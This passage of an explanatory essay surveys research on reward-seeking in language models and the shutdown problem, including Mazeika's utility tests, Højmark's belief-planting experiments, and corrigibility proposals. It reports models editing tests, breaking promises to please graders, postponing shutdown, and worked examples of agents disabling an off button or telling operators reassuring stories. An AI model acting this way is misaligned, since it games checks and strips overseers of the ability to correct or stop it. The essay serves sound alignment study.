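These results make it unlikely that the answers are random. But they don't show whether the utilities are aims or derived values, because choices based on any fixed list of numbers contain no cycles. The delivery robot's state values would pass the test perfectly, and so would a ranking copied from an opinion poll. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. They suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, many of the preferences may be people's derived values, which the models absorbed without the aims behind them.

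### Testing for means and ends

Mazeika and colleagues tested directly whether models value some situations for what they lead to. They wrote 20 small scenarios, including one about working hard for a promotion, each with two starting states and two final states. Each starting state leads to each final state with some probability. For example, the good final state might follow the first starting state 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent of the time.

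If only the endings matter, and $r$ is the reward for an ending, the utilities of the starts should be

$$U(\text{start 1}) = 0.7\, r(\text{good}) + 0.3\, r(\text{bad}), \qquad U(\text{start 2}) = 0.2\, r(\text{good}) + 0.8\, r(\text{bad}).$$

With rewards of 1 and 0 for the endings, the starts are worth 0.7 and 0.2. The researchers looked for the rewards that came closest to reproducing all four utilities and measured the remaining error. This test isn't trivial, because only two of the 24 ways to rank four states without ties are compatible with the equations.

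The error was much smaller for larger models. It stayed large when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as ones in which hard work made a promotion less likely. So the larger models' preferences about starts and endings are roughly what we would expect if they valued the starts as means to the endings.

The models could produce this result without working out the values of the starting states from the probabilities. People praise hard work partly because it often leads to success, and a model could learn to rate it highly from what people write without ever considering promotions. Its utilities would then fit realistic probabilities but not unrealistic ones, as observed. A more informative test would be to convince a model that hard work no longer leads to promotion at a certain company, and then see whether it still prefers hard work there.

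The test also can't show whether an outcome is valued for its own sake or as a means to something else. It treats the promotion as an end, but people usually want a promotion for the money, status or interesting work it brings. And because the researchers fitted separate rewards to each of the 20 scenarios, a good fit in all of them could come from one simple aim, 20 unrelated ones, or anything in between.

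Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount in 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices were close to a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a payment delayed by $n$ months is divided by $1 + kn$. They were far from the exponential curve that a fixed discount factor would give. This suggests that the preferences don't come from a single reward with a fixed discount factor.

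Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference just because time passes. If $k$ is 0.1 per month, $1,200 in three months is worth about $923 today, so the model should take $1,000 now instead. If both payments are 60 months further away, the $1,200 is worth about $164 and the $1,000 about $143, so the model should prefer to wait for the larger payment. Once the 60 months have passed, it should switch to the $1,000. Many people also choose this way, so GPT-4o may have learned the pattern from human text.

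### How much the answers depend on the question

Language models often answer differently when a question is reworded, and a utility function that changed with every rewording would reveal little about a model. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, and after long passages of unrelated programming text. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

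This answers the simplest form of the objection. But a correlation over many situations depends mostly on the large differences, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid impact, so it can be high even if many close choices are reversed. And every version still required the model to choose one of two options.

When models had no clear preference, they often chose by position. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which situation came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the question doesn't allow it. They support this by showing that the utilities fit better after averaging over both orders. But averaging would also improve the fit if the habit were a meaningless bias that sometimes hid a weak preference. Adding a third answer, "no preference", would help distinguish these explanations.

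Close choices matter most for the study's best-known result, which is that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get such exchange rates, the researchers asked about different numbers of lives $N$ and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b .$$

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. If $a$ is the same for two countries, a difference of 2.3$a$ in $b$ produces an exchange rate of ten to one. A modest but consistent preference for one country can therefore look like an enormous difference in how much the model values people.

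An agent with the simple aim of saving as many lives as possible would have a straight line instead of this curve, and the same line for every country, so GPT-4o's answers don't come from that aim. They don't establish that it has the opposite aim either. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked outright, but they take the pattern in its forced choices to be its real values. The model may instead have two sets of answers that disagree, and we would need to see what it does when lives are at stake to know which set matters.

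Fine-tuning can also change these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 answers from a simulated assembly of US citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political leaning weakened. The model might have adopted the citizens' aims, or just learned how such people answer.

More recent models may also recognise the questions as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model that had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader wanted. It chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward this choice. GPT-5.5 similarly treated such a conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. These transcripts show that a stated preference for users can be a means to a good grade,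 but the researchers picked them by hand, so they don't show how often this happens.

### What training leaves behind

In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik argues that training a model on a reward doesn't necessarily make that reward the model's goal. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people care about love, family or their legacy, and few try to have as many descendants as possible. A lot of optimisation can also produce something with no goals at all, such as a bottle cap.

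Mikulik adds that a trained system usually doesn't receive the reward before it acts. The training program uses the reward between actions to adjust the system. He concludes that the system can't be pursuing the reward itself, because it has no direct access to it. At best, the system pursues some internal representation that matches the reward.

Alex Turner's 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target* describes how training strengthens whatever computation produced a rewarded action. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may therefore learn to pick up rubbish when it sees some. It doesn't need the concept of reward to do this, and it may have no interest in seizing the computer that records its score.

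If Turner is right, an agent will learn many separate preferences, each tied to whatever was present when it was rewarded. Højmark and colleagues recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features help determine what the agents do there. The red doors in Mikulik's maze are this kind of feature.

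Beren Millidge's 2023 post *AGI will have learnt utility functions* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what planning requires. An agent that plans has to rate situations it has only imagined. On a small board, it can look up the reward for each square, but nobody can write a formula that rates every possible situation in the real world. The agent must therefore learn from experience to estimate how good a situation is, and its estimates will be approximate. If Millidge is right, even an agent built to maximise a utility function will act on something much messier than the rule its designers had in mind.

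In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes considers agents that choose between plans by consulting a learned value function. Training keeps this function close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two may differ in new ones, and then the agent follows the value function. The reward can correct the value function only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to change the reward function itself.

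Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses to try an addictive drug because taking it conflicts with their learned values, even though it would produce a strong reward in the brain. Some people with an addiction take medication that blocks the drug's pleasant effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function to match their values. Most of us approve of this, but a designer who relied on reward to control an agent would be alarmed if the agent did the same.

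Byrnes doesn't think designers can solve the problem just by training for longer. The more closely an agent's desires match the reward, the more the agent will exploit any mistakes in the reward. For example, a penalty for lying applies only when somebody notices the lie, so a well-trained agent may learn to avoid getting caught. If training stops earlier, the agent's desires depend more on accidents, such as what it happened to learn first.

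Byrnes is mainly writing about future AI that works like the human brain, and his account doesn't fit all language models. Some training methods, including the widely used GRPO, have no separate value function. They compare several answers to the same question and make the better ones more likely. Any preferences the model has are then in the network that writes the answers.

Mikulik's point about access is also weaker for language models than for an agent in a maze. A student can't see the marks while writing an exam, but can still try to please the examiner. A language model has read a lot about training and graders, so it can also form beliefs about what earns a reward. Mikulik and Turner are right that training needn't produce a model that acts on such beliefs, but it sometimes might.

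### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour isn't enough to detect it, as the earlier results about inferring goals from choices would suggest. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to follow the developers' wishes and one that aims only for a high grade will do the same thing.

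The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs by training them on thousands of documents written by a language model, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one version, the documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the same model was trained on documents that stated the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what users prefer, not how any AI behaves, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

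If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader for, users against}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader against, users for}),$$

where logit $R$ = ln($R$/(1 − $R$)). A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. The logit makes it possible to compare habits that are common with habits that are rare.

The researchers had to give the two parties opposite wishes. In early trials, they changed what the model believed about only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want them too, and used them.

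To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak, because the original model already favoured the grader.

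The researchers then examined four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 for capabilities only, with no safety training. At each stage, they made 36 copies of the model, covering three coding-style choices and every pair among four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law). Averaged over 14 coding task sets, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main task sets.

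In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
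|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model's preference for keeping a promise is much like the robot's preference for the lane, since it reverses when a belief about what leads to reward changes. The same model also changed its quotation marks and how it handled errors to suit the grader. One aim combined with a few beliefs predicts these changes, while a list of separately learned habits wouldn't. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can have many preferences that derive largely from something simple.

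This is still only partial evidence. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. At the early stage, for instance, both sets of documents made the model more honest than before, perhaps because they mentioned promises so often.

The method also can't show why a model wants to please its grader. The model may want a good grade for its own sake, or because a bad grade would lead the developers to change it. Either way, its behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training can favour, and argues that there is no special reason to expect it over the others. Like the promotion in the test by Mazeika and colleagues, the reward may itself be a means to something that researchers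 haven't checked.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Both had learned to edit the tests meant to check their work. On short Python tasks, the average difference in how often the model used comprehensions, depending on which style the grader favored, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a few tricks.

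Language models may still apply what they learn only in certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated readily on other graded tasks. But if a user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it refused just as the normal version did, unless the researchers told it that they would grade the answer and made a grader clearly visible. The model seeks reward when it expects a grade and otherwise keeps its earlier preferences, so its preferences don't seem to all follow from one aim.

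### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Neither the o3 experiment nor the one with Claude explains why training would strengthen a concern with graders. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to predict how training changes traits that the reward doesn't target. In the simplest case, each answer becomes more likely in proportion to its reward $w$. If $z$ is 1 for answers with a certain trait and 0 for the others, the share of answers with the trait changes by

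$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where the bars stand for averages.

Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20 of 100 attempts. Of those 20, 16 succeed, as do 48 of the other 80, and each success earns a reward of 1. If the next attempts resemble the successful ones, the share in which the model thinks about the grader rises from 20 to 25 per cent (16 of 64). The Price equation gives the same increase, 0.032/0.64 = 0.05. The reward depended only on success, but thinking about the grader became more common because attempts that included it succeeded more often. In language models trained with GRPO, estimates from the Price equation closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured.

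Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It describes in numbers which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. One such argument is the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

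A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose that, on one kind of task, a model uses a special trick in 10 per cent of attempts, works out what the grader is checking in 0.1 per cent, and does neither in the rest. Each round of training multiplies the weights of the first two methods by 1.2, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. After 60 rounds on the same kind of task, the model nearly always uses the trick. The trick is still a hundred times as common as working out what the grader is checking.

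If the 60 rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets only six rounds and its weight triples from 0.1 to 0.3. Thinking about the grader helps with every task, so it gets all 60 rounds and its weight rises from 0.001 to about 56. It then accounts for about 98 per cent of attempts. Under these assumptions, training on varied tasks produces one general strategy instead of ten task-specific tricks.

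A toy model in *Physics of RL* shows the same pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant, and the required variety follows roughly a power law. The rise in reward-seeking during o3's training fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because the model had simply had more training by the later stages. A proper test would compare models given the same amount of training on more and less varied tasks.

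Doing what the user wants also works in many environments. If graders always rewarded it, varied training would favour it as much as seeking reward. Seeking reward has an advantage only where graders reward something else, such as code that passes the tests without doing its job. Better graders would reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking, but they wouldn't remove the tendency from a model that already has it.

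Developers seem to have reduced cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 per cent. These figures measure behaviour and not motives, so a low rate could come from a model whose goal is to do the task properly, or from one whose goal is a high grade and which predicts that graders will now punish cheating.

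## The shutdown button: controlling an agent through its reward

Developers who penalise cheating are trying to control a model through its reward. A penalty's effect depends on the values the agent derives from the reward, as a small example with an off button shows.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step of work, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. After each step, there is a 10 per cent chance that an operator presses the button, which switches the agent off permanently. The reward rule doesn't mention the button, and an agent that is off earns nothing.

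If the agent simply keeps working, its value is the reward for the present step plus the discounted value of the next one, which it reaches with probability 0.9:

$$V = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26 .$$

The agent can also spend one step disabling the button. It earns nothing during that step, and the operator may still switch it off at the end. If it stays on, it can then work for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Disabling the button is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so an optimal agent does it. This doesn't require a fear of death, because being off means earning no more reward.

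### A penalty for tampering

The obvious remedy is a penalty for disabling the button. It has to be larger than the difference between the two values, which is 8.1 − 5.26 = 2.84. A penalty of 5 would do, but only in this world and with this discount factor:

| γ | Chance of a press per step | Working on | Disabling the button | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 8.1 | 2.84 |
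| 0.9 | 1% | 9.17 | 8.91 | None needed |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 98.01 | 47.76 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 9.17 | 89.1 | 79.93 |

In the second case, the agent leaves the button alone even with no penalty, because a press is too unlikely to justify a step that earns no reward. In the third, a penalty of 5 has no effect. The designer can't predict what the agent will do from the rule "−5 for tampering" alone, because that depends on values the designer hasn't computed. In a more complex world, computing them may be as hard as solving the logic puzzles.

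The calculation is unnecessary under a different rule, where the agent gets no reward for any work after it has tampered with the button. Disabling the button is then worth 0 for any γ and any chance of a press. This rule requires a record of whether the agent has tampered, like the record of whether the author's book has had a reader every year.

Both rules also need a definition of tampering. Suppose the agent can give up one step's reward to tell the operator a reassuring story, which permanently lowers the chance of a press from 10 to 5 per cent. This is worth 0.81 × 6.90 = 5.59, slightly more than continuing to work, so the agent will tell the story if the definition covers only the button and its wiring.

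In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) reject penalties for this reason. They call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, including by switching it off. In their view, a penalty for deception only gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that carries out this search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which a good engineer wouldn't do.

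### Why so many rewards favour staying on

The agent in the example has one particular reward, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens in a given world when the rewards vary. In its main example, an agent at a junction can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't come back. Each room has two places past the entrance. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either place for as long as it likes, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and must leave the other at once.

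Whenever a reward function makes the left-hand room better, swapping the rewards of the matching places in the two rooms makes the right-hand room better. So at least as many arrangements of the same rewards favour the right-hand room as favour the left. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour something, they are counting in this way, over all the ways to distribute a given set of rewards among the states.

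They prove a similar result about shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward per step, which corresponds to a γ very close to 1. For such an agent, only the place where it ends up matters. It can stay for ever in one place on the left, two on the right or the shutdown state. If these four have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the arrangements. The agent can also alternate between the two places on the left, which can only give it another reason to avoid shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove that for every reward function, at least three-quarters of the arrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown in this world. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, which offers far more alternatives, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes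 it optimal to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions $R$, of what an optimal agent can get from there on:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[\, V^*_R(s) - R(s) \,\bigr].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can no longer influence the reward for the state it is in, and the fraction in front converts the total to a reward per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state has. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 0.67, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The place on the left where the agent can stay has a power of 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

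The theorems assume a finite world that the agent observes completely, and an agent that acts optimally. The tendency can also disappear when γ is low. With γ = 0.5 and a 10 per cent chance of the button being pressed, the working agent leaves the button alone, because continuing to work is worth 1.82 and disabling the button is worth only 0.9. More power doesn't always make an action better, either. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the others it is a detour.

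The exceptions can also be very simple. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent whose reward is negative in every state except shutdown, where it is 0. This agent shuts down as soon as it can. Changing the working agent's reward from 1 to −1 per step has the same effect.

### What counting reward functions can't establish

Designers don't pick a reward function at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

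In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar apply the counting argument to trained agents. They assume that training fixes what an agent does in the states it has visited, and that every reward function compatible with this behaviour is equally likely. Suppose the agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down, and some reward function makes shutdown optimal. Swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives a reward function for which shutdown isn't optimal, provided γ is high enough. If there are nine such states, every reward function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so the chance of shutdown is at most one in ten.

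Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. Listing more things it could do with the snake, such as scaring children, doesn't much lower the chance that it will walk away. What agents learn in training carries over to new situations, though often imperfectly, so I think Thorstad is right that we can learn little about trained agents from the count.

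*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a second paper by the same philosopher, disputes the counting itself. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 places to stay and the two rooms have three between them, about 97 per cent of the arrangements favour Dreamland. Either most agents would happily go there, in which case the problem has an easy solution, or they would see that all the places in Dreamland are much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents do.

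This objection doesn't affect the working agent. Its reward is fixed, so there is nothing to count, and a hundred dream states with a reward of 0 are worth no more to it than one. The agent disables the button because its goal is open-ended and it can't pursue that goal while switched off. Many other goals that take a long time, such as making paper clips or curing diseases, would give an agent the same reason to disable the button.

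Values derived from very different rewards may therefore share a pattern, with low values where the agent is off or trapped and high values where it has many options. An observer can look for this pattern even when the values are too complicated to read state by state. Finding it reveals little about the agent's aim, because many different aims produce it. The observer learns more if the pattern is missing, which may mean that the agent has a short horizon, finds its work unrewarding, or cares about something other than how much it gets done.

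### What a request to stop tells the agent

So far, we have treated a press of the button only as bad luck for the agent. Thorstad points out that a request to stop also carries information. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

Suppose the agent cares about people's welfare, and the operator reaches for the button only when the work has started to do harm, which gives the agent a reward of −1 per step. Working forever is then worth −10 and being off is worth 0, so the agent has no reason to interfere with the button. But this works only if the agent already cares about the harm, and an agent that gets a reward of 1 per step whether or not its work does harm doesn't care.

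Uncertainty about the goal isn't enough either, according to Soares and colleagues. They imagine an agent that is meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction and must learn what produces it. The agent would want to know whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

### Utility indifference: compensation for being switched off

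Soares and colleagues look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

A reward for being switched off can meet the second and third conditions if it is the right size. Suppose the working agent gets a single reward $c$ on the step after a press. Continuing to work is then worth (1 + 0.09$c$)/0.19, disabling the button is worth 8.1 + 0.09$c$, and spending an unrewarded step to press the button itself is worth 0.9$c$. The agent disables the button if $c$ is below about 7.4, presses it if $c$ is above about 12.3, and keeps working if $c$ is in between. The safest choice is 10, because working would be worth 10 if nobody ever pressed the button. The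 agent then gains nothing by influencing the operator and loses a step's reward by trying.

However, a fixed shutdown reward becomes wrong when the agent's reward per step changes. If the reward per step rises to 2, disabling the button is worth 17.1, while continuing to work is worth only 15.3. If it falls to 0.5, pressing the button is worth 9, while continuing to work is worth only 7.4.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way to keep the agent indifferent. His motivating scenario was an AI that people can blow up if it turns against them, and which would therefore try to take control of the detonator. Soares and colleagues examine a version of his method in which the payment adjusts itself. The agent acts once, sees whether somebody presses the button, and acts again. With $U_N$ for the normal goal, $U_S$ for the goal of shutting down, and $a$ for the first action,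 the utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{without a press},\\ U_S + f(a) & \text{after a press}, \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

The first part of $f$ compensates the agent for what it expected to achieve if nobody pressed the button. The second part subtracts what it expects to gain from the shutdown goal. After a press, $f$ is a constant that the second action can't change, so the agent does whatever is best for shutting down. Before a press, it behaves exactly as if it believed that nobody would ever press the button. For the working agent, continuing to work is then worth 10 and disabling the button is worth 9, and continuing to work remains the better option if its reward changes.

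But an agent that behaves as if nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button working. If a cable comes loose and repairing it takes one step that earns no reward, the agent values repairing it at 9 and ignoring it at 10. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent won't accept even the slightest loss to its normal goal to prevent a broken button, however low a broken button scores under the shutdown goal. An agent that writes software for heavy construction machines, for example, won't put any effort into making them stop when somebody presses the button.

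The compensation can also give the agent an incentive to get its button pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from just watching the coin is 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. If nobody presses the button, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the compensation after a press is also 10. The agent builds the arm because it then gets 10 however the coin lands. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people switch it off.

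Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the problem with the coin. They find the broken button harder, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also makes it careless. They say Armstrong's own version avoids the carelessness, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore lists a wish to preserve the switch as a separate requirement.

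Shutting down is also hard to define. An agent constructing a building may endanger people if it stops immediately, but dismantling the building first could take days.

### Byrnes: judging the whole plan

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes suspects that preferences purely about future states can't make an agent corrigible. An agent that wants whatever future its overseer would want might kill the overseer and examine their brain to find out exactly which future that is. Byrnes therefore proposes an agent that scores every plan on how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paper clips" and on how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both.

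The word "remain" matters because an agent that cared only whether people were in control at the end could take over now and hand control back later. People often use concepts that describe a whole course of events. "Going to the football game" covers the journey, the match and what happens afterwards, and people don't think of it as a ranking of final states.

Suppose the working agent gives a plan a bonus $w$ if the operator stays in control throughout. Working on is then worth 5.26 + $w$, and disabling the button is still worth 8.1. The bonus must exceed 2.84, or 47.76 in the case with γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of a press. These are the same numbers as for the penalty, so the designer still has to know the values when using a weighted sum. (Byrnes leaves open whether the agent should combine the scores in some other way, such as by rejecting any plan with a low score for control.)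 Unlike the penalty, a bonus based on a good concept of control also covers the reassuring story and other tricks that the designer didn't foresee.

The proposal then depends on the concept "the humans remain in control." Critics in the comments call the proposal far too abstract, and one asks Byrnes to define the concept mathematically for a toy world. Until somebody does this, nobody can check whether a clever plan could satisfy the concept while defeating its purpose. Byrnes agrees that nobody yet knows how the agent should learn the concept or what it should do in strange situations where the concept breaks down. He suggests that the agent could give plans involving such situations a lower score or ask a person. He knows of no argument that the problem is insoluble, and points out that people have both kinds of preference and have still invented rocket engines.

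His answer to the problem of the broken button is that an agent that planned to remove its own concern for human control, or to build a successor without that concern, would give the plan a low score and reject it. He admits that this doesn't cover agents that do such things by accident.

### Thornley: no preference between long and short histories

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *The shutdown problem* that it would be difficult and costly to deprive agents of every means of resisting shutdown, so designers should look for preferences that give them no motive to resist. Thorstad explains a theorem of Thornley's that shows an obstacle to finding such preferences. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by backward induction, and that it doesn't care about manipulating the shutdown button for its own sake. Such an agent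 reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens without a press, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what happens after one.

Thornley's solution is to remove the preference. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where the history ends when the agent is off. Together with some further conditions, this leads to a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent ignores how likely the different lengths are. The working agent then compares its options separately for each length:

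| Steps before the agent is off | Work from the start | Disable the button first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 |

Disabling the button reduces the agent's reward by exactly 1 for every history length. Its only advantage was making long histories more likely, and the agent ignores that. The agent therefore keeps working, whatever γ and the chance of a press are. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that such an agent can still be useful, because it prefers doing more work to doing less within any given length.

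Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents in this way on small grids, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to postpone its shutdown. The reward for coins shrinks if the agent keeps choosing histories of the same length. The agents learned to choose each length almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for the length they chose.

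Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. On a grid where histories last two steps but the agent can extend them to five, an ordinary agent extends them to get more coins, while a neutral one does so only half the time. The loss can be arbitrarily large, because the extra steps could lead to any number of coins. He compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes whether or not he goes to prison, forgetting that not paying makes prison more likely.

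Suppose the working agent's operator never touches the button, but the agent's battery has a 10 per cent chance of failing permanently after each step, and one unpaid step of maintenance would prevent this. If a dead battery also ends the history, the agent refuses to do the maintenance, and the value falls from 8.1 to 5.26. It also won't spend a step repairing a broken button.

Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, and he reads them as accepting the loss in return for safety. The loss seems tolerable when people can look after the battery and the button themselves, but it is harder to accept for an agent that has to work alone for years.

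### Would a capable planner keep such preferences?

By contrast, Byrnes describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as expecting that powerful AI agents able to carry out long, inventive plans will act on preferences about the distant future. In their view, corrigibility goes against the nature of such agents. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that strong optimisation removes any waste people can predict. If only the work done in the long run counts, an agent that leaves its button alone is predictably wasteful, because it gets 5.26 when it could get 8.1.

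Byrnes partly agrees. He expects powerful AI to have preferences about the distant future and criticises people who think we can do without them. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have overlooked agents that also have other preferences. Such agents could be only modestly less powerful and could still plan, invent and improve themselves. He accepts that an agent that cares only about future paper clips will make more of them than one with other preferences too, just as an agent free to remove the atmosphere's oxygen has an advantage over one that isn't.

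One commenter thinks that Byrnes has misread them, and that they apply utilities to whole possible worlds, not just to outcomes. Another notes that the work on indifference already used utilities over complete histories. The form of the preferences is therefore less in dispute. For any behaviour, some utility function over histories makes it optimal, so one that makes an agent leave its shutdown button alone certainly exists. The open question is whether training can produce a preference like this that persists when the agent becomes much better at planning.

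Tests of language models can't settle this, but they show how current models behave. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into recorded programming tasks and gave seven models a way to check that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks, and no model complied every time. Some carried on after confirming that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for instance, postponed a shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. This looks more like the working agent's reason for disabling its button than a wish to survive, although the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones.

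### Changing the reward or changing the values

A designer who wants the working agent to leave its button alone can also keep the reward the same and change the agent's stored values. If the designer lowers the stored value of "working with the button disabled" from 10 to 5, the agent estimates that disabling the button is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. This is less than 5.26, so the agent keeps working.

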